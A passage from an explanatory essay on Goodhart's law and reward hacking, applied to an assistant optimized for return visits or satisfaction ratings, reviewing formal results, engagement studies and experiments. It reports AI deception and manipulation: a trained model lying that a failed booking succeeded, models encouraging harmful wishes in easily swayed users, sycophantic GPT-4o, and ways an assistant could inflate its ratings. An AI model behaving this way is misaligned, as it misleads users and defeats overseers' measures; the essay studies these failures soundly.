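With a hundred times as many options, the gap between wanting and liking roughly doubles, so a designer who mistook the wanting score for a liking score would make a larger error. But liking also roughly doubles, so the man is worse off only compared with a system that could pick by liking directly, which would reach 3.24. An imperfect correlation between wanting and liking is therefore not enough to predict harm.

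Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a general result of this kind. If the goal and the error in the proxy are both normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal rises without limit as the optimizer selects for higher proxy scores. The illustration meets their condition, since liking has a variance of 1 and the difference between wanting and liking has a variance of 0.8. They call the effect benign, although the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero among the selected options. In the illustration, it is only about 0.2 among options with a wanting score above 3. So if a company found that visits barely predicted enjoyment among its most successful tactics, that would not yet be evidence of harm.

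However, the normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare, which may be the wrong assumption about cues. Suppose one of the 1,000 options includes a cue that adds 10 to wanting and nothing to liking. A system that compares all 1,000 will almost certainly pick it, and average liking drops to 0, the same as for an option drawn at random. A system that compares only ten, drawn at random, now does better, because it will miss that option 99 times in 100 and average liking will be about 0.91.

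A distribution is heavy-tailed when extreme values are fairly common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the error has a heavy enough tail and the true value does not, selecting for ever higher scores eventually returns the average true value to what it would be without selection. If the error's tail is light enough, they find that the true value can rise without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that when the error is heavy-tailed, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

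Their results on selection assume that the error is independent of the true value, which they acknowledge seems false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption in an example where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the goal falls towards its minimum. This might happen with an assistant that gets people to come back by leaving them frustrated, perhaps by telling them only half a story.

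Which kind of tail a measure has is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs that learn to predict how people would rate a piece of text, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about learned ratings of text, but it is no evidence about how strongly a notification can make people want to open it.

### Splitting effort between quality and cues

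In a second illustration, also with invented numbers, the system can do more than pick from a list. The company has ten units of effort to split between the quality of the conversations, q, and the design of cues such as notifications and cliffhangers, c. The effects are:

wanting = q + 2c

liking = q − 0.5c

Moving one unit from quality to cues adds 1 to wanting and subtracts 1.5 from liking. Of that loss, 1 comes from the poorer conversation and 0.5 from the annoyance of the cues. If the company caps c at 1, a system that maximizes wanting will put one unit into cues and nine into quality. With no cap, it will put all ten into cues.

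As a baseline for these results, suppose the untrained assistant puts five units into quality and one into cues, and wastes the other four.

| Version of the assistant | Quality (q) | Cues (c) | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| After training, with a cap of 1 on cues | 9 | 1 | 11 | 8.5 |
| After training, with no cap | 0 | 10 | 20 | −5 |

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy and ending with a lower true reward than the system had at the start. By that definition, the assistant with no cap is reward hacking and the capped one is not, even though the capped one falls short of the best possible liking of 10.

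The company could not have foreseen the reversal from its earlier data. Suppose it had compared many versions of the assistant that all put one unit into cues and differed only in quality. Wanting would have been q + 2 and liking q − 0.5, so the two would have been perfectly correlated. Yet optimization without a cap takes liking to −5, while optimization did no harm in the previous illustration, where the correlation was only 0.6. A correlation reflects only the variation in the data, and the cues did not vary across those versions.

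A reversal requires a gaming lever, here an action that raises wanting without raising liking, and enough optimization pressure for the system to find it. A system that only compared slightly better and slightly worse conversations would never find cliffhangers. The lever must also raise wanting more per unit of effort than better quality does. If a unit of effort on cue design added only 0.5 to wanting, the system would put all its effort into quality and liking would reach 10.

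Liking can fall even if the cues are not unpleasant. If they had no direct effect on liking, the version with no cap would still end with a liking of 0, because it would have no effort left for the conversation. If a tactic is harmless and takes no effort away from anything else, liking need not fall, though it may stop improving. A designer can therefore check what any tactic adds to the score, what it adds to enjoyment, and what it displaces.

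The rat experiments with salt and opioids give a reason to expect such levers. They showed that some causes of wanting do not depend on liking, and a system that controls cues can use at least some of them. We are much less certain how strong those causes are in a conversation on a phone. The weights of 2 and −0.5 have no empirical basis, and they are fixed, whereas a real cue's effect on wanting may grow with repeated exposure.

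### What the formal results assume

Several theorems generalize the effort example, though each depends on assumptions that a happiness measure may not meet. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with several attributes that a person values and limited resources for producing them. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes. The paper proves that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective.

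Their example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they optimize only the first two. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. In the simulation, it ended below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers chose to optimize.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result: optimizing any incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off by any chosen amount. The proof assumes that the person's utility rises with every attribute, that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall very low.

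In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because the harm depends on how low the neglected attribute can go. In Neth's example, the value of a world is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and a machine that maximizes happiness alone ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a small gain if it began with 2 of each. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do damage even when such a limit exists.

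Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and any world in which it sank to its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start. If the man's enjoyment is all that matters, the condition holds if he enjoys his evenings at all. Neth also points out that the theorem about neglected attributes doesn't require everything in the proxy to be valuable, so it can apply to return visits even if they have no value in themselves.

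The more doubtful assumption is that producing enjoyment always uses resources that could have produced wanting. Good conversation often produces both, and maximizing visits gives no reason to remove enjoyment that helps bring people back. The theorem therefore fits best where the company has already improved the conversation as much as is useful and has to get further visits some other way.

An objective that includes every attribute can still fail if it weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with the same attributes as a person's true values but trade them off at different rates. In the effort example, suppose people find the cues slightly pleasant, so that liking is q + 0.1c. Wanting and liking now both rise with quality and cues. A system that maximizes wanting without a cap still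 puts all the effort into cues, which produces a liking of 1 when 10 was possible.

Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds with bounded attributes, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise unless another falls. In a separate model with continuous values, they show that a proxy can match the true values almost everywhere and still peak at the worst outcome. They build that proxy by adding a narrow spike and acknowledge that it is not natural. Both results show that harmful proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

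*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe no matter how the optimizer searches. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true goal rank some pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. Wanting is hackable in the effort example because it ranks nine units of quality and one of cues above ten units of quality, while liking ranks them the other way round.

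"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when a system can vary its behaviour continuously, for instance by adjusting the probability of each action, some change in policy will raise the proxy score while lowering the true one, unless both measures rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This holds even among only the policies that score well on the proxy. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

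*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal counterpart to the lever. If a small change to a policy raises one measure and lowers the other, and the system can freely vary its behaviour around that policy, then the two measures rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the effort example, moving effort from quality to cues is such a change.

The outlook is better when the company restricts the system to a fixed list of policies, such as a few staff-approved scripts. Skalse and colleagues prove that at least one informative proxy is then unhackable without duplicating the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a gap in that proof, which fails if the policies differ along only one dimension. But return visits may not be that safe proxy, so the company would still have to check how much people enjoyed each script.

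Unhackability is also a strict standard, because a proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it misorders are ones that no training process would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues caution that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments in which other researchers deliberately built flawed proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some earlier experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed.

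The amount of optimization may matter as much as the choice of proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system does worse by maximizing a fixed proxy than by acting without any information, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people value. They also prove that a limited amount of optimization does better than none for some proxy, even one with very little information.

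The pessimistic result assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about other outcomes, or only about those in the same known group. This assumption seems too pessimistic for everyday enjoyment, since someone who liked one joke will probably like a similar one the next day. Marklund and colleagues argue that such generalization would not help enough in complex settings, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

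Limiting the pressure requires knowing when to stop, which can't be learned from the proxy. Across the three versions of the assistant in the effort example, liking goes from 4.5 to 8.5 to −5, so the company should have stopped at the second version. But wanting rises from 7 to 11 to 20, so a company that tracked only return visits would see each new version as an improvement.

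## Using engagement and choice as the target

Companies that know this risk still track return visits, partly because behaviour is easy to record. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* how Twitter ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a person would reply to a tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes. Surveying the same users would produce far less data.

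The economic theory of revealed preference also offers an argument of principle for using behaviour. It holds that a person who picks one thing when they could have had another shows that they prefer it. If the man who lives alone opens the assistant every evening when he could ignore it, the company infers that he is better off with it.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer preferences from choices without other sources, such as introspection and discussion. *Recommended Selves* (2026) applies his argument to recommendation systems. A person may watch one video instead of another because they prefer it, or only because it was eye-catching, and the system logs the same choice either way.

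### A model of watching more than you want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns this objection into a mathematical model. It begins with a guest at a party who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

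Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two decision-makers sharing one feed. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 looks ahead and considers what the whole visit is worth. They take system 2's preferences to be what the person really wants.

Suppose the assistant offers the man a stream of short anecdotes. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After each anecdote, system 1 reacts first. The anecdote appeals to system 1 with probability p, in which case he goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls p the moreishness of the content. System 2 decides whether he continues only when system 1 is indifferent. After each anecdote, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Otherwise, all further anecdotes are worth nothing to it.

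An anecdote is worth v on average while system 2 is interested, and W is the value of whatever else he could have done with the time. If he opens the app, the averages for a visit are:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items he watches while system 2 is interested, and the second covers those he watches afterwards because system 1 keeps him going. The table uses the invented values v = 3 and W = 1.

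| Version of the feed | q | p | Items watched | Net value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds his interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions both double the length of his visits, but one doubles the value he gets and the other halves it. A company that measured only session length couldn't tell them apart. In the last version a visit would leave him worse off, so system 2 never opens the app. If the company kept increasing moreishness, engagement would rise steadily until its most engaged user suddenly quit.

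The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model cares only about its users' welfare, but it takes long sessions as a sign of it. They prove that if moreishness is the only thing the platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with a net value of zero. The value can't fall below zero, because the user's system 2 knows what to expect and stays away from a feed that would leave him worse off. A real user who underestimates how long he will stay could end up below zero.

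Moreishness can still increase net value. Suppose funnier anecdotes are also harder to stop watching, so that v is 3 + p. With q at 0.8, the net value rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from 0 to 0.55, then falls to zero at about 0.94. Sessions get longer across this whole range, so engagement is a good guide to net value only until p reaches about 0.55.

Engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse, if content holds their interest for longer but each item is worth less. The paper's example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spread a recipe over six messages would increase engagement in the same way.

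System 1 and system 2 don't correspond neatly to wanting and liking, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that their labels don't depend on the familiar psychological theory. System 1 is the closer match to wanting, since it keeps a person going without any judgement that continuing is worthwhile. But the person may continue because he expects the next anecdote to bring a resolution, which is wanting, or because this one delighted him, which is liking. System 2 is further from liking because it weighs the whole visit against the alternatives, as a considered desire does. The man could enjoy every anecdote and still wish at one in the morning that he had gone to bed, or he could find some back exercises tedious and still be glad that the assistant had talked him through them.

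The model therefore explains how engagement can differ from what people want on reflection, with or without a loss of pleasure. It also partly supports the company's choice to measure return visits. Since only system 2 decides whether to open the app, an unprompted return should be better evidence of what the user wants on reflection than a long stay. A return prompted by a notification is weaker evidence, because cues can also trigger wanting. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about posts that people see through other apps, without system 2 having had a chance to decide against it.

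### Temptation, alternatives and items nobody tries

The Kleinberg model is mostly about how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model what they pick. Each item has an enrichment, meaning its inherent value to the person, and a temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The person chooses whichever option scores highest on:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

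Here λ is the weight the person gives to enrichment when choosing. The options include whatever they could do away from the platform. The following example uses invented numbers. In it, λ is 0.25 and the man's alternative is to scroll through alarming news.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Quiz | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Celebrity gossip | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
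| Alarming news elsewhere | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |

If the assistant suggests only the documentary, he goes off to read the news and gets an enrichment of 1. If it suggests the quiz, he stays and gets 5. If it then adds gossip to the list, he picks that and gets 2. Under revealed preference, an extra option can't harm him because he could ignore it, but here it lowers his enrichment from 5 to 2. Anwar and colleagues admit to a similar weakness in one of their own group, who ordered a DVD of the nearly four-hour film "Lawrence of Arabia" and returned it unwatched four months later.

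The provably best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the person will choose something else. When the alternative is better than anything on the platform, that can mean recommending something dull so that the person is more likely to choose the alternative. In simulations, this policy beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings. Ranking by clicks also beat ranking by ratings when the alternatives were worse than the platform, simply because it kept people away from those alternatives.

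The simulations assume the model that the policy was designed for, so they are stronger evidence that the method is consistent than that it works on people. A test with real film ratings has the same weakness, because the dataset had no clicks and the researchers had to simulate them. The method also assumes, plausibly, that ratings are more reflective than choices.

Users can resist a service that optimizes for engagement by refusing tempting items, but *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) shows why this is hard. In its example, a person wants calm music while working, but the service gains from longer listening. If livelier music would keep them listening three times as long, the paper's formula implies that they must turn it down more than two-thirds of the time before the service gains more by offering calm music.

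Choices can also mislead when temptation plays no part in them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always choose the option they value most. Everyone quite likes popular items, while a few people love niche items and the rest dislike them. If few enough people love niche items, a system that maximizes engagement never offers one, so it never identifies those people. Clicks also show only which item someone chose, not how much they valued it.

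Besbes and colleagues compare this with a system that first offers one item of each kind, then drops the niche one if the user's choices suggest they don't like it. For a platform that gives enough weight to the future, the second system raises users' utility by 53 percent and lowers engagement by 0.12 percent. The man might happily click on jokes for a year with an assistant that never offers him chess, which he would have loved. His choices would be good evidence that he prefers jokes to nothing, but they wouldn't show whether he would like chess.

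### What people said about the feeds they engaged with

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison of engagement with stated preference. They recruited 806 Twitter (now X) users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

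The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. But users valued the algorithm's selection only slightly more overall, and they valued its political tweets less. A company that checked only the overall average would have missed the problem with political content.

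Readers also felt happier after the algorithm's tweets, by 0.12 standard deviations, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. Engagement seems to have favoured tweets that provoked strong feelings, pleasant or not, which makes it a poor guide to valence. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, suggests this may happen because fast emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered ones, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them more easily. Lerman bases this argument on earlier research, not a new measurement.

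The audit was run at a single point in time on a crowd-working site, and users rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling. Its question about what people wanted to see also measures opinion more than pleasure. However, later studies that gave people more say over their feeds are consistent with its findings. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), feeds that young adults arranged for themselves resembled the engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48 percent of the time and the baseline 29 percent of the time. People who filled in a structured form instead showed no reliable preference.

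### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Field experiments have since altered people's feeds for weeks or months. In one by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), nearly 5,000 Americans used either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction, according to Science Media Centre Spain's summary, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). Neither result shows whether people enjoyed the feed more.

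In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) gave 9,386 people a browser extension that either left their feeds alone or applied one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The alternatives favoured material such as reliable news and posts likely to appeal across political divides. People with the alternative rankings spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, than people with ordinary feeds. The rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties but had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Replacing an engagement-based ranking with one that experts consider healthier therefore doesn't guarantee happier users.

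In a smaller experiment, hiding hostile posts worsened people's mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues followed 664 people for six weeks while an extension hid rude and hostile posts from some of them. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among those with the filter, and loneliness by 0.34. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect. The harm was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, which suggests that the filter also removed some of their contact with others.

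Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for four weeks reported slightly higher well-being (by 0.09 standard deviations). A platform can apparently do some harm overall even though removing its most hostile content makes things worse. Designers therefore have a reason not to treat engaging but unpleasant content as worthless. An argumentative conversation may be part of what keeps the man from feeling alone.

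### Working for time on TikTok

Those experiments compared feeds without separating how much people wanted them from how much they liked them. In *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026) compared wanting with liking in two preregistered experiments (they published their plans in advance). They looked for three features of established addictions: unusually strong wanting, a gap between wanting and liking, and continued effort for a reward that has lost its value.

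In the first experiment, 95 people aged 18 to 27 came to a laboratory twice, about a week apart, to work for time on TikTok in one session and Netflix in the other. On each trial, they could do a bout of fast mouse-clicking for two to five points or wait just as long for one point. The easiest bout required 30 percent of their maximum speed for 8 seconds, and the hardest required 90 percent for 17 seconds. They believed their points would decide how much of a ten-minute break they could spend on the platform instead of reading magazines, although everyone got the same time. Three times during the break, they rated how pleasant they found it.

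The researchers estimated wanting from the pattern of choices, using these formulas:

subjective value = b × R − k × E²

probability of accepting = 1/(1 + e^−(a + subjective value))

R is the number of points, E is the effort, and b and k are the person's sensitivity to each. The acceptance bias, a, is the person's general readiness to work, whatever the offer. When the subjective value is zero, a person with a bias of 0 accepts half the time and a person with a bias of 1 accepts 73 percent of the time. Gunschera and colleagues treat this bias as their measure of wanting.

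The gap between wanting and liking was 0.37 standard deviations larger for TikTok than for Netflix, and the data were about 145 times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. The gap was larger because people found TikTok less pleasant than Netflix but were about equally willing to work for it. This only partly resembles addiction, where wanting grows while liking stays flat or falls. The evidence for equal wanting is weaker, since the data were only three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, and a small difference remains possible.

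The second experiment, run online, had 235 participants, of whom 122 agreed that they felt addicted to TikTok and 113 disagreed. Everyone did a clicking task for access to TikTok under two conditions, once with the app as normal and once in greyscale with the sound off. Before each task, they scrolled for a minute and a half in that condition so they knew what they were working for. Removing colour and sound reduced their liking by almost a full standard deviation but barely changed the acceptance bias (estimated effect −0.005).

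People who felt addicted did not show clearly stronger wanting than the others, or a larger gap between wanting and liking. They also did not keep working more persistently for the spoiled version of TikTok, which was grey and silent. They liked ordinary TikTok more than the others did, and their liking fell more when it was spoiled. In both experiments, scores on the most widely used questionnaire about social media addiction were unrelated to wanting or to the gap.

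Gunschera and colleagues conclude that the gap between wanting and liking is "present in form but absent in mechanism", because it came from less pleasure rather than stronger wanting. They suggest that people who feel addicted may be unusually sensitive both to having the reward and to losing it, and that the questionnaires may capture distress or a sense of lost control. They stress that such feelings are real and that the platforms' designs may still do harm, but doubt that treatments borrowed from drug addiction are the right response.

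The greyscale result could also mean that the acceptance bias is a poor measure of wanting for TikTok. Refusing a bout saved no time, so some people may have clicked just to have something to do, and would have done so for either version. The task also measured willingness to work for later access, without the cues that trigger wanting on a phone. It did not test the pull of the next video while someone is scrolling, which system 1 represents in the Kleinberg model. Gunschera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine reactions to cues, and that brain imaging or drug studies could test wanting more directly.

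Whichever explanation is right, the acceptance bias would have made a bad happiness score. It was about the same for TikTok as for Netflix, and the same for normal TikTok as for a grey, silent version that people enjoyed far less. These results also show that a designer who looks only for signs of craving could miss a product that attracts people no more than usual and gives them little pleasure.

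### When a choice is good evidence

Choices are most informative when people know the options, have decent alternatives and decide without a prompt. The man's decision on Monday to ask for another chess lesson on Thursday meets these conditions better than his decision at midnight to hear one more anecdote. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement leaves users close to the best possible outcome if nothing on offer is very moreish and every item is worth about the same. An assistant that helps with crosswords may come close to meeting these two conditions, but one that also offers gossip and alarming news probably does not.

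Some evidence suggests that following people's choices can benefit them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalized rankings produced substantial gains in consumer surplus compared with a uniform list of bestsellers, although some people gained much more than others. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. Economists usually estimate it from choices, so the result is weaker evidence about how people felt afterwards.

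A company can also look for signs that engagement no longer tracks welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues propose most of the signs below, though each can also have a harmless cause.

| Sign | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions lengthen while fewer people open the app | People who expect to get stuck are staying away | Casual users left for a competitor |
| Many people leave at a suggested break | Impulse was holding them there | They had nearly finished anyway |
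| Autoplay increases viewing of gossip far more than of science | Gossip is the more moreish of the two | Short clips suit autoplay better |
| People spend more time than they say they want to | Some of their use is unwanted | They understate what they want out of embarrassment |
| More people turn on break reminders as engagement rises | Users are trying to restrain themselves | The setting became easier to find |
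| Satisfaction rises with session length and then falls | The content is valuable but hard to leave | Long sessions happen on bad days |

A company can detect several of these signs from behavioural data alone, if it records who stays away and when people leave as well as how long they stay. Comparing randomly chosen groups with and without break reminders would rule out some of the innocent explanations. But none of the signs makes a good target in its own right. For example, a company could minimize unwanted time by driving everyone away.

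## Using self-reported satisfaction as the target

A company that no longer trusts the man's visits as a guide can ask him how he feels. He can then report things that logs don't record, such as regret at having stayed until one in the morning. But his answer depends on more than his pleasure, and an assistant trained to get a good score can influence many of the other factors.

### Four reports that sound alike

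The company could word the question in at least four ways. Each answer would partly reflect liking, in the sense of conscious pleasure, but also something else.

| Report | Example | What it adds to liking |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary feeling | "How do you feel right now?", at a random time | Mood from unrelated causes, and irritation at the interruption |
| Rating of one interaction | Thumbs up or down after a reply | Usefulness, expectations and politeness |
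| Remembered episode | "How was yesterday evening?" | Memory, which is selective |
| Judgement of life as a whole | "How satisfied are you with your life?" | Comparison with other people, with the past and with earlier hopes |

The man's report of how he feels at the moment is usually closest to liking, because he has little to remember or work out. But it also reflects his sore back and the weather, so the company needs many answers to tell how much the assistant contributed.

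Memory also distorts self-reports, because people judging a past episode tend to rely on its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. In the 1990s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for a minute and once for a minute and a half, with the water warming slightly during the last 30 seconds. Most volunteers chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. Similarly, an assistant might earn a good rating the next morning for a dull evening if it saved its best joke for the end.

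The wording of the question also affects the answer. After a grim conversation about his taxes, the man might answer yes to "Was this helpful?" but no to "Did you enjoy this?" If the assistant has a name and asks for the rating in its own voice, he may feel rude giving a low score.

People can also change how they use a scale without feeling any different. In a simple model:

report = shift + stretch × feeling

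Suppose the man's feeling is 5 out of 10, his shift is 0 and his stretch is 1, so he reports 5. After a month of hearing about people lonelier than he is, his shift might rise to 2, and he would report 7 for the same feeling. If instead a wonderful visit from his sister changed his idea of a perfect day, his stretch might fall to 0.8, and he would report 4. Reporting habits like these may be one reason ratings did not change in the drug experiments where effort fell.

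One check is to have him rate a few fixed descriptions of other people's weeks as well as his own. If his scores for the same descriptions rise, he has probably changed how he uses the scale. The check isn't conclusive, because thinking about lonelier people might also cheer him up.

### Raising the score without raising the feeling

The assistant can use each of these ingredients to inflate his rating. It can praise his letter to the council in return for a good one. It can ask for the rating just after he has laughed rather than the next morning, when he is tired. It can mention that many people his age have nobody to talk to, or tell him to expect a dull evening so that an ordinary one exceeds his expectations.

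The assistant can also raise its average rating by choosing who answers. Suppose 70 of the company's users had a good conversation and would rate it 4.5 out of 5, while 30 had a poor one and would rate it 2. If everyone answers, the average is 3.75. If the assistant asks all 70 satisfied users but only five of the others, the average rises to 4.33, although the conversations haven't changed. Driving dissatisfied users away has a similar effect.

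A model can learn such tactics in training without anyone programming them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more of the kinds of reply that users had approved, and the updated model then talked with the users again.

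In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, which earned their approval before they could find out it had failed. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from going instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

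In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft. The researchers made only some users easy to sway, and hinted at this in the users' background descriptions. Even when the easily swayed users were 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. A company that tracked the average rating, or read a few dozen conversations, would probably not have noticed.

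Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent this by mixing in safety training and by having another model filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The experiment shows that training can produce manipulation if some users reward it, but not how many real users would. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting, but they think it is plausible for at least some minorities of users. They also point out that some weaknesses, such as being unable to see what the model has done, affect all users equally.

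### How chat assistants learn from approval

Short-term approval already shapes much of how commercial chat assistants talk. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of writing. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, here called a preference model, learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well when a rater can judge success immediately, for example by checking that code runs. A rater who reads advice about a marriage can't see how it turns out and can judge only how it sounds.

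Companies can add their own users' ratings to this process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

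OpenAI had tested the update beforehand. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and released it. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter people excessively.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together, not just the new reward, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem. OpenAI also says this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs up seems harder to interpret.

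### Experiments with flattering advice

OpenAI's account shows that people can approve of a sycophantic model, but it doesn't show how the model's advice affects them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested those effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models thousands of personal questions and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of the online forum disputes in which forum members had judged the user to be in the wrong.

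The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

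The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants reported | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
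| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more, and some called it objective or fair. Half of those who got sycophantic advice apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with three-quarters of the rest. Neither a warmer tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI changed the effect on their judgement. Labelling the advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people.

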